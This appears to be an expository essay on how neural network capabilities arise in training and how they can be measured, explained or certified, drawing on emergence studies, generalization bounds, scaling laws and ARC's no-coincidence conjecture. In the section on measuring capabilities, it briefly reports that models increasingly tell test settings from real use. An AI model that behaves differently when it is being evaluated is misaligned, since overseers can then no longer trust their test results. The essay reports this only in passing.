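# Explaining and certifying capabilities that neural networks acquire through training

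## Capabilities that training produces and nobody designed

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets automatically by working through data in a process called training. A capability is a task that the trained system performs at or above a stated level on a stated range of inputs, such as translating French into English or finding a bug in a program. Engineers write the training procedure but not the translation rules or the bug-finding method, and mostly they could not write these down if asked. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the inner workings of networks, humans do not design these capabilities, and developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

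Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which likens research on them to natural science. Researchers usually discover that a model can do a task by testing it, and only then ask why it can. Some capabilities are emergent, meaning that smaller or less trained models lack them and nobody predicted them from those models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these unexpected capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk.

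### Weights and gradient descent

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small function that takes in several numbers and puts out one:

$$\text{output} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m + b)$$

The $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are adjustable weights, and $b$ is an adjustable constant called the bias. The activation function $\sigma$ is fixed and nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. The architecture determines the number of neurons and how they connect, which defines an enormous family of possible functions. Each set of weights specifies one function in that family.

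Training is the search for a good member. It starts from random weights and needs a loss function, which puts a number on how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Then it moves the weight the other way. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

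$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a weight stands at 0.5, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.3. That is gradient descent. The computer applies it to every weight, again and again, and afterwards the researchers try the network on a test set, examples that played no part in the training.

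This procedure includes nothing about French grammar or software bugs, and it is short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that works on sequences of tokens. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary: a word or part of a word in a language model, but it can just as well be a number. A very small transformer is enough to show the parts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers that read four integers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Call any of these a max-of-four network. Given 12, 55, 3 and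 40, it should answer 55. The whole computation fits on four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
h &= xE + P \\
A &= \mathrm{softmax}\left(hQK^{T}h^{T}/\sqrt{d}\right) \\
h' &= h + A\,hVO \\
\text{logits} &= h'_{\text{last}}\,U
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the embedding. The matrix $E$ holds a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 64 possible tokens, and the network looks up the vector for each token in the input $x$. It then adds a vector from $P$ that depends on the token's position, because the vectors from $E$ don't encode the order of the tokens.

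Attention, on the second and third lines, moves information between positions. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ produce a score for each pair of positions, and the constant $d$, here 32, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A position with a larger share contributes more. What it contributes depends on $V$ and $O$, and the network adds the result to the vector already there.

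On the last line, $U$ converts the vector at the final position into 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The output is the answer with the highest logit.

Larger transformers stack many such layers, and most also include a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer. The MLP processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplying the result by another matrix. The max-of-four networks have no MLPs.

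These matrices contain 8,320 weights in total. The weights would fit on about twenty printed pages, and a reader would have a complete description of the network but no idea how it finds the largest number.

### Measured, explained, certified

Someone who claims to know what a model can do may have measured the capability, explained it, or certified it. Measuring it means running the model on some inputs and counting its successes. Explaining it means identifying where it comes from or which computation produces it. Certifying it means being able to show others, in a statement they can check, that this particular model meets a specification under stated assumptions. A specification states precisely the inputs, the correct outputs and the required level of performance. None of these achievements guarantees the others, though people often confuse them.

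Capabilities are usually measured without being explained or certified. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In controlled evaluations, with explicit instructions and network access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. This result is informative and rather alarming, but it does not identify which computation inside the model plans an attack, and it guarantees nothing about targets that were not in the test. Tests of much less dangerous capabilities have the same limits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

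Researchers can explain a capability without certifying it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. They had also run the network, but their explanation does not depend on scoring its answers, and it does not show how often the weights carry out the strategy correctly.

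The max-of-four networks are the opposite case. Gross and colleagues can prove such a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input and counting the correct answers. This proof treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't explain how the network picks a number.

Here the measurement is also the certificate, because the test covered every case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It estimates the average output of networks made only of MLP layers from their weights, without running them on any input. Its main networks have random weights and perform no useful task, so there is no capability to explain, but the paper does show that a network's average behaviour can be estimated before anyone measures it.

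### Why training produced it, and how the network does it

There are two ways to explain why a network can add on a clock face. The first is to describe the mechanism, which is the computation inside one trained network that produces the behaviour. Here, the weights turn the numbers into waves, combine the waves and recover the sum. The second is to explain why gradient descent, given this architecture, data and learning rule, ends up with waves rather than carrying. Knowing the mechanism is not enough to explain this. An explanation of the second kind is a first-principles explanation if it is deduced without first seeing the trained network.

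Stein and Raidl call the two corresponding kinds of ignorance prediction opacity and learning opacity. Prediction opacity means that we do not know which patterns in the world the finished function encodes, and a whole research field studies it. Learning opacity means that we do not understand how the weights change during training and what phenomena result, and they find it largely underexplored. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the study of mechanisms to biology and argue that a theory of training should become the physics of deep learning. Though optimistic about such a theory, they concede that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks learn what they do, and they describe the study of mechanisms as still largely qualitative.

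Lillicrap and Kording expect a network's training to be easier to explain than the trained network, though this is not obvious. They argue that people understand the training code and teach it to students, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They also doubt that a network trained on a hard task can be explained briefly. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a comparably short recipe for Go. Competence in the everyday world, they add, depends on many particular facts that can't be condensed, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by clowns.

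Stein and Raidl argue that researchers with the code, data and settings have a complete representation of the learning process, but that this does not amount to understanding it. They cite an experiment in which a network trained successfully with one method of drawing its random starting weights and failed with another, though the methods differed in only one parameter. Researchers can seldom tell in advance which choice will work, and often guess.

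Both points seem right, and they are compatible. The recipe for training is short, but nobody can foresee much of what it produces. The balloon argument is strongest against capabilities that consist largely of stored facts, but adding on a clock face is an algorithm, and algorithms can be short. Sharkey and colleagues also set a more modest standard for understanding a network, which is to know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. An explanation of one capability can meet that standard even if most of the network is still not understood.

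### Proof, statistical confidence, estimate

Certificates differ in how strongly they support the performance figure they contain. The strongest kind is a proof, which establishes that performance for every input the specification covers. A proof does not show that the specification captures what people want, or that the system will receive only those inputs in use.

If a max-of-four network correctly answers 3,000 inputs drawn at random, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand, because a network with a failure rate of one in a thousand would pass this test slightly less than 5 percent of the time. The sample may still have been lucky, and the test doesn't show where any remaining failures are, though there could be more than 16,000 of them.

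Wu and colleagues deduce their estimates from a network's weights, using some approximations. Their theorems bound the average error over many randomly drawn networks, but don't establish how large the error is for the particular network someone wants to use.

People settle for the weaker kinds because the strongest is often unattainable. Running a network on every possible input is a valid proof method, but it quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get longer.

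### A network small enough to check completely

The max-of-four networks find the largest of four numbers, a task that one line of ordinary code does without errors. They are useful to study because a computer can check their answers on every possible input. Each of the four numbers can take 64 values, so there are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every case. A fifth number would push the count past a billion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible inputs that are just ten tokens long.

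Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starts. The networks' accuracy over all inputs averaged 99.92 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A network with average accuracy gets about 13,400 inputs wrong.

Every other method can now be checked against the network's true performance. If a proof that takes less computation guarantees only 90 percent accuracy for a network at that average, its guarantee is almost ten points below the true figure. We can also check whether a confidence interval from a sample contains the true accuracy, and calculate the error in an estimate from the weights. An explanation of the mechanism has to fit the inputs that the network gets wrong as well as those it gets right. None of these comparisons is possible for a large language model, because its true accuracy is what people are trying to find out.

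The max-of-four network is also an unusually easy test. Nobody disputes what "largest" means, no new kind of input can appear after the test, and the network has one layer, while a large language model has dozens. Failing on it therefore counts heavily against a method, but succeeding is weaker evidence that the method would work on large models, because most of the difficulties in explaining and certifying them are absent here.

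## Why theory seldom predicts a capability

A language model with more weights and more training is nearly always better on average than a smaller one, and researchers can forecast that average quite well. They have been much worse at predicting which tasks the larger model will manage. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault and suggested trying another kind of model of about the same size. Google's later model PaLM kept the same general design but had 540 billion weights, and it beat chance.

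Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give this as an example of the unexpected effects of scaling in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance and then climbs. Scores on three-digit addition began to climb at 13 billion weights in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. The threshold for a task can evidently differ between model families, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower it.

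### Jumps in the model and jumps in the metric

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that a jump can come from researchers' choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities look emergent, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable improvement.

A model's test score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even when its per-token accuracy improves steadily. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the test gives credit only when all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$ then scores $p^{10}$. It scores 0.1 percent at a per-token accuracy of 0.50, 11 percent at 0.80, 35 percent at 0.90, and 90 percent at 0.99.

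Wei and colleagues had seen part of this on six tasks, where small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't compound over a long answer.

A smoother metric isn't necessarily better, either. If a sum comes to 9,413 and the model writes 2,413, three of the four digits are right but the answer is off by 7,000. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but rises gradually under a finer one. The label hardly matters for prediction. If per-token accuracy follows a smooth curve, a forecaster can extend the curve and raise it to the tenth power to predict the jump in accuracy on ten-token answers. Where Schaeffer's explanation holds, the capability was predictable from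 per-token accuracy.

Switching to a continuous metric doesn't always remove a sudden jump in scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 benchmarks with pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, which is continuous, and the turning point remained. The Brier score, another continuous metric, also improved past this threshold, but it had begun to improve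 earlier.

Du and colleagues therefore propose to define emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This is tidier than a definition by size, because a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern on an artificial recall task, with the smallest model a partial exception. Still, the figure of 2.2 comes from a graph, not from a theory, and it would probably change with a different corpus or tokenizer.

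Random variation makes capabilities even harder to predict. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add, using hundreds of random seeds. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. Researchers usually train only one network at each size, so they might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on the seed. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

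They saw the same split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer in each, and continued training them on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored almost zero. Above 20 percent, all of them scored around chance or better. At 10 percent, they divided into two groups. The failing group had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, so much of the apparent breakthrough was learning to reply with a letter.

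In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies of the weights saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did, and the timing varied between seeds. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave the right token rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart.

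Baherwani and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parallel attention computations in each layer. They took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy evidently had most of what it needed but was attending to the wrong parts of the input. In a separate artificial task, nudging the network towards the correct attention pattern removed the long plateau, and the network learned almost at once. The models were small, and most of the language tests used a single prompt each, but an artefact of scoring would not produce these results.

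Some thresholds follow from the architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Such results can rule out a capability before training, but they don't show that a model with enough layers will learn it. Zhao and colleagues found sizes at which addition was learnable but most seeds failed. This is harder to forecast than a sharp threshold because the forecast has to include the probability of a successful run, and nobody trains the largest models hundreds of times to estimate that probability.

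### Bounds on every function at once

The oldest theoretical approach asks when good performance on training examples carries over to new ones. A classical generalization bound answers for a whole class of functions. If the class contains $|H|$ functions and there are $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

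The more functions there are, the more likely one of them fits the examples by luck, and the last term accounts for this.

This bound is too loose because it has to cover every possible setting of the weights. A max-of-four network has 8,320 weights. If each takes up 32 bits, there are $2^{266{,}240}$ possible settings, and $\ln|H|$ is about 184,500. Bringing the last term down to one percentage point then takes about 923 million random examples, which is 55 times the number of possible inputs. With fewer than about 92,000 examples, the bound on the error is above 100 percent, which theorists call vacuous because every network satisfies it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the immense number of parameters in modern networks.

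PAC-Bayes bounds deal with this by replacing the count of functions with a measure of how far training moved. Before seeing the data, the theorist chooses a prior $P$, a probability distribution over networks. Training leads to another distribution, $Q$. One standard form of the bound is

$$\text{true error of } Q \le \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

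The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is small when $Q$ favours networks that were already likely under $P$. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives good bounds for networks that compress well.

Some such bounds are now non-vacuous for language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and that Lotfi and colleagues obtained one in 2024 for LLaMA2, a large language model. The LLaMA2 bound applies to a version with its weights compressed to 2 bits each and may not hold for the original. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds on token-level error for models of 7 to 70 billion weights adapted with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Only the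 added weights count towards the bound. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a tighter form of the bound to models that grade answers.

A good bound still needs a prior that gives enough weight to networks that perform well, as *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) points out. Even a tight bound takes the training error as an input, so it can help certify a network after training but doesn't predict that training will succeed. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks had perfect accuracy on sums of the lengths they trained on but failed on longer ones, which even a perfect bound for the trained lengths would not have predicted.

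### Nobody can write down the data

A theorist needs a description of a network's training data to derive what the network will learn. One sentence is enough to describe the data for the max-of-four task, but nobody has a comparable description of the text of the internet. Simon and colleagues count this lack among the main difficulties.

Text has regularities such as Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Shuffling every word in a library would preserve Zipf's law, but no network could learn to translate from the result, so whatever makes translation learnable is in the structure that shuffling destroys. Theorists often work with random numbers from a bell curve instead of real text, which makes the equations solvable but leaves out most of what a language model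 learns.

I don't think this obstacle has to be permanent, since a theory can use measurements where it lacks a formula. For networks that stay close to their starting weights, theorists already predict test error accurately from measured properties of the data. But these networks hardly change their internal representations, and changing them is much of what makes ordinary networks powerful. Simon and colleagues suspect that models often learn mostly from a small set of statistics, but which ones is still an open question.

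### Forecasting the average

Scaling laws are the best predictive tool the field has. In their simplest form they relate the final loss $L$ to training compute $C$ through a power law:

$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

Researchers fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to smaller models and extrapolate to larger ones. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such laws have held across many orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate the final loss before paying for a large training run. The exponent $b$ still comes from experiments. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably calculate it in realistic settings from the data and architecture alone, before training.

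A loss forecast is also a forecast of an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on three-digit addition, and a model goes from a loss of 5 on those tokens to zero. The average loss falls by 0.00005, which nobody would notice on the curve. Du and colleagues make the same distinction in symbols. The probability of a correct answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

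where $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the loss on that answer. The scaling law predicts $L$, and a particular skill depends on $\ell$.

In practice, loss and benchmark scores often move together. On the eight benchmarks that improved from the start, Du and colleagues found correlations between loss and score of −0.96 or stronger, across models of different sizes. So a developer who keeps the data and architecture fixed can predict a broad benchmark score from the loss, after measuring both on earlier models. This method fails on the four benchmarks with a threshold, where a forecast would be most useful. Their scores were flat at losses above 2.2, so a developer could not use those scores to predict the loss at which improvement would begin.

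### Equal loss, different algorithms

Two networks can also reach the same training loss in different ways. One might learn a rule for addition that works at any length, and another a procedure that works only at the lengths in the training data. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer adders behaved like the second network, while some deeper networks learned something that carried over to longer sums.

This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that models with equal loss perform equally well. But they used broad benchmarks to compare models trained on one corpus, while Zhao and colleagues deliberately tested outside the training range, where differences between algorithms mostly show up.

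There is also evidence that networks converge. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They also cite studies in which internal representations grow more alike as models get larger and better, though the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured. If training usually led to one algorithm, theorists would need to find only that one. At present it is reasonable to hope for this on ordinary inputs, but it is a poor assumption when certifying what a network does on unusual ones.

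### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think that these problems will be solved. They propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how weights, internal representations and performance change during training. They think prediction is hard because enormous numbers of weights interact with each other and with complicated data, not because the training process is hidden. Researchers know the training equations exactly and can record every weight at every step, which is more than most sciences can do with the things they study.

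They offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. They can also imagine a network with infinitely many neurons per layer, whose behaviour is often simpler but still informative about finite networks. Simple empirical laws, of which the scaling laws are the best known, describe some large-scale quantities. Theory can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Different architectures, trained on different data, often show the same behaviour.

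One of the empirical laws shows what sort of understanding they have in mind. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $s$, the loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the bottom. Gradient descent with learning rate $\epsilon$ gives

$$w^{\text{new}} = (1 - \epsilon s)\,w$$

If the curvature $s$ is larger than $2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight swings further and further out. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In experiments that compute each step from the full training set, the curvature rises to about this limit and stays there. Theorists have since explained that training doesn't diverge because the swings push the network towards flatter regions. The prediction is precise and correct, but it is about curvature rather than a capability such as arithmetic or translation.

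Learning mechanics also gives up worst-case bounds in favour of accurate predictions of the average case. This seems sensible, because a bound on every possible function has to allow for weights that no training run would reach. But when half the runs learn to add long numbers and half don't, the average describes neither group. A theory of the average case would have to predict the whole distribution of outcomes, including its two peaks.

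I find the case persuasive for loss, curvature and learning rates, but much less so for capabilities. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms to biology, and the study of capabilities to psychology, which they place furthest from physics. They expect large language models to be difficult, and hope in the near term for theories of the parts. Their list of problems for the next decade includes predicting the scaling exponents and describing natural data. So even if learning mechanics achieves its goals, a developer may still be unable to use it to predict whether the next model will be able to find bugs.

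### Computation without a shortcut

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He points out that the same law of gravity applies on Earth and to the Moon's orbit, while most predictions about neural networks hold only in settings close to those that produced them. He also raises the possibility that much of what networks compute has no short or humanly understandable description.

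Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, made this possibility more definite in his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* His central idea is computational irreducibility, which means that for some processes, the only way to find the result is to carry out the steps. His favourite example is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the row starts with a single black cell, the sequence of colours that cell takes looks random. Nobody knows a real shortcut to finding its colour after a billion steps, though nobody has proved that there is none.

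Wolfram trained very simple systems of this sort by making random changes and keeping those that did not worsen performance. The systems learned their tasks, but he could find no plan in how they did them. He concluded that training picks out pieces of computation that happen to fit together, as a builder makes a wall from irregular stones. If so, no explanation of how such a system works will be much shorter than a list of its pieces.

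Something like this is probably true of parts of large networks, but their capabilities may still be explicable. You can guess that half the cells in Rule 30's middle column are black without computing any of them, and you will be very nearly right. An average can have a short explanation even when the individual steps have none, and a capability is a matter of performance over a range of inputs. Training can also produce a tidy algorithm, as it did in the networks that learned clock arithmetic with waves. How often it does so in large models is an empirical question.

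### Coincidences need reasons

Mathematicians tend to believe that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, and number theory explains why.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain neural networks by deduction from their weights, has turned the principle into a formal conjecture. Eric Neyman presented it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), using reversible circuits instead of networks. A reversible circuit is an arrangement of logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

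For $n = 10$ there are $2^{20}$ such inputs, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles its bits at random, each input has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 inputs should do so. The chance that none does is around 1 in $10^{445}$, so a circuit with property $P$ must surely have some structure that accounts for it.

The conjecture makes "must surely" precise by positing an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with property $P$, some advice makes the program accept, and the length of that advice grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the circuit. For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. The advice serves as an explanation, but it can fall short of a proof because the program may wrongly accept some of the remaining 1 percent. A version with no exceptions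 would imply that NP equals coNP, roughly that every true statement of the form "no solution exists" has a short proof whenever solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists think this is false.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. Even if it is true, it guarantees only that the advice exists, and finding it could be hopeless. For a network with a trillion weights, advice of polynomial length could also be extremely long. ARC and Wolfram could both be right if the explanations exist and a computer can check them, but they are far too long for anyone to read.

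Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, openly acknowledges that his programme takes a lot for granted. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he complains that he can observe GPT-5.6 solving randomly generated maths problems at a high rate but can't deduce that rate from how the model works. In physics or number theory, he argues, people have eventually understood essentially every such surprise well enough to calculate roughly what they observed.

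His first bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, including those in neural networks. He thinks this is very likely. His second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, so perhaps it could find their explanations too. He thinks this is less than 50% likely.

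That caution seems right to me. Mathematicians had noticed by 1852 that four colours seem to be enough for any map, but the proof took until 1976 and needed a computer. The comparison is a little unfair, because ARC would settle for good estimates that fall short of proof. But mathematicians also choose problems partly because they hope to solve them, and nobody chose the contents of GPT-5.6 that way. Gradient descent also needs a score to improve. Next-token loss is easy to compute, but Christiano's hope depends on someone working out how to set up a comparable search for explanations.

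Even if both bets succeed, they would explain networks that already exist, and developers might still have to train the next one to learn what it can do. Christiano hopes to find a way to predict when a model's accuracy will deteriorate as its inputs change. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

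## Stating the claim and measuring it

Since theory seldom predicts a capability, developers have to test for it, and a test can settle only a claim that is precise enough to be false. "This model can add" doesn't qualify. It leaves open how long the numbers are, how many mistakes are acceptable, and whether the model may use a calculator. Gross and colleagues state their claims about the max-of-four networks in a form that fits any capability with a scorable output:

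$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b$$

Here $M$ is the system under test, $t$ is an input and $l$ is its correct answer. The input distribution $D$ sets how likely each input is. The scoring function $f$ gives each output a number, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $D$, so the claim is that the average score is at least $b$.

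For a max-of-four network, $D$ can be uniform over all possible inputs, $f$ can check whether the highest logit belongs to the largest number, and $b$ can be 0.999. A network with the average accuracy of 99.92 percent meets this bound.

A different $D$ could reverse the result. Suppose a network fails whenever all four numbers are below 7. There are $7^4$ = 2,401 such inputs, or 0.014 percent of the total, so the network could still pass at 0.999. But it would always be wrong if a nursery used it to find the age of the oldest of four children under 7.

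### A claim about addition

A claim about a language model needs a longer specification. For multi-digit addition, the claim could be that one particular version of the model scores at least 0.99 on average on the following test. The test draws two whole numbers independently and uniformly from 0 to 9,999,999,999 and asks the model for their sum, in a fixed wording, with no tools, at most 500 tokens of output and a single attempt. A reply scores 1 if its last number equals the sum, ignoring commas, and 0 otherwise.

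Every phrase in the claim can change the result. About 81 percent of these pairs consist of two ten-digit numbers, and pairs in which both numbers are below 1,000 come up on average once in $10^{14}$ draws, so the score is evidence only about long sums. The all-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual improvement on individual digits look like a sudden jump.

Failures on the hardest sums can also go unnoticed in the average. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry starts in the units column and passes through the other nine. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45 percent of the time, and whether each later column produces one depends on the incoming carry only if its digits add up to exactly 9, which has a probability of one in ten. A carry therefore passes from the units column through all the others in this way about once in two billion sums. A model that got every such sum wrong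 could still average above 0.9999.

People who care about those cases can make a worst-case claim, which replaces the average over $D$ with the lowest score on any input. One wrong answer refutes the claim, and a sample can confirm it only if it includes every input. Even a max-of-four network with average accuracy fails it. An average is usually good enough for translation software, but few people would accept one for a system that decides when a train brakes.

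The claim also has to specify whether it covers one network or every network that a training method produces. The 151 max-of-four networks have an average accuracy of 99.92 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, a spread that large means at least one network scores below 99.7 percent. The bound of 0.999 therefore holds for a typical network but not for every network trained with the same code.

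Finally, $M$ includes the prompt, the tools, the computation allowed per answer, and the number of attempts, as well as the weights. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time, ten independent attempts and a reliable checker to pick out a correct one raise its success rate to 99.9 percent.

### Where the template breaks

Research, unlike addition, has no obvious range of inputs and no undisputed right answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) complete its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the inference and serving code that runs finished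 models.

With those rates, an even mixture of monitoring and serving code would give an overall score of 52 percent, and a mixture with nine serving tasks for each monitoring task would give 30 percent. "Research" has no natural $D$ that would settle which mixture to use. The mixture can also change over time. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate the agents' improvement.

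The scoring function is a worse problem. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. This result is informative, but $f$ here is the researchers' opinion of what would help METR, and another laboratory could grade the same designs differently without making a mistake. For open-ended skills, then, the template can express a claim about a fixed set of tasks and a named panel of judges, which is much narrower than "the model can do research".

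### How many trials

Nobody can run all $10^{20}$ ordered pairs in the addition claim, so a tester draws $N$ of them from $D$ and takes the average score $\hat{s}$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this is likely to be from the true average $s$, provided that the draws are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1:

$$P\left(|\hat{s}-s| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

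For 95 percent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $N$:

$$N = \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of one percentage point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) requires about 18,400 samples. Half a point requires four times as many, about 73,800. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 18,400 random sums give the same margin for $10^{20}$ possible sums as for a million.

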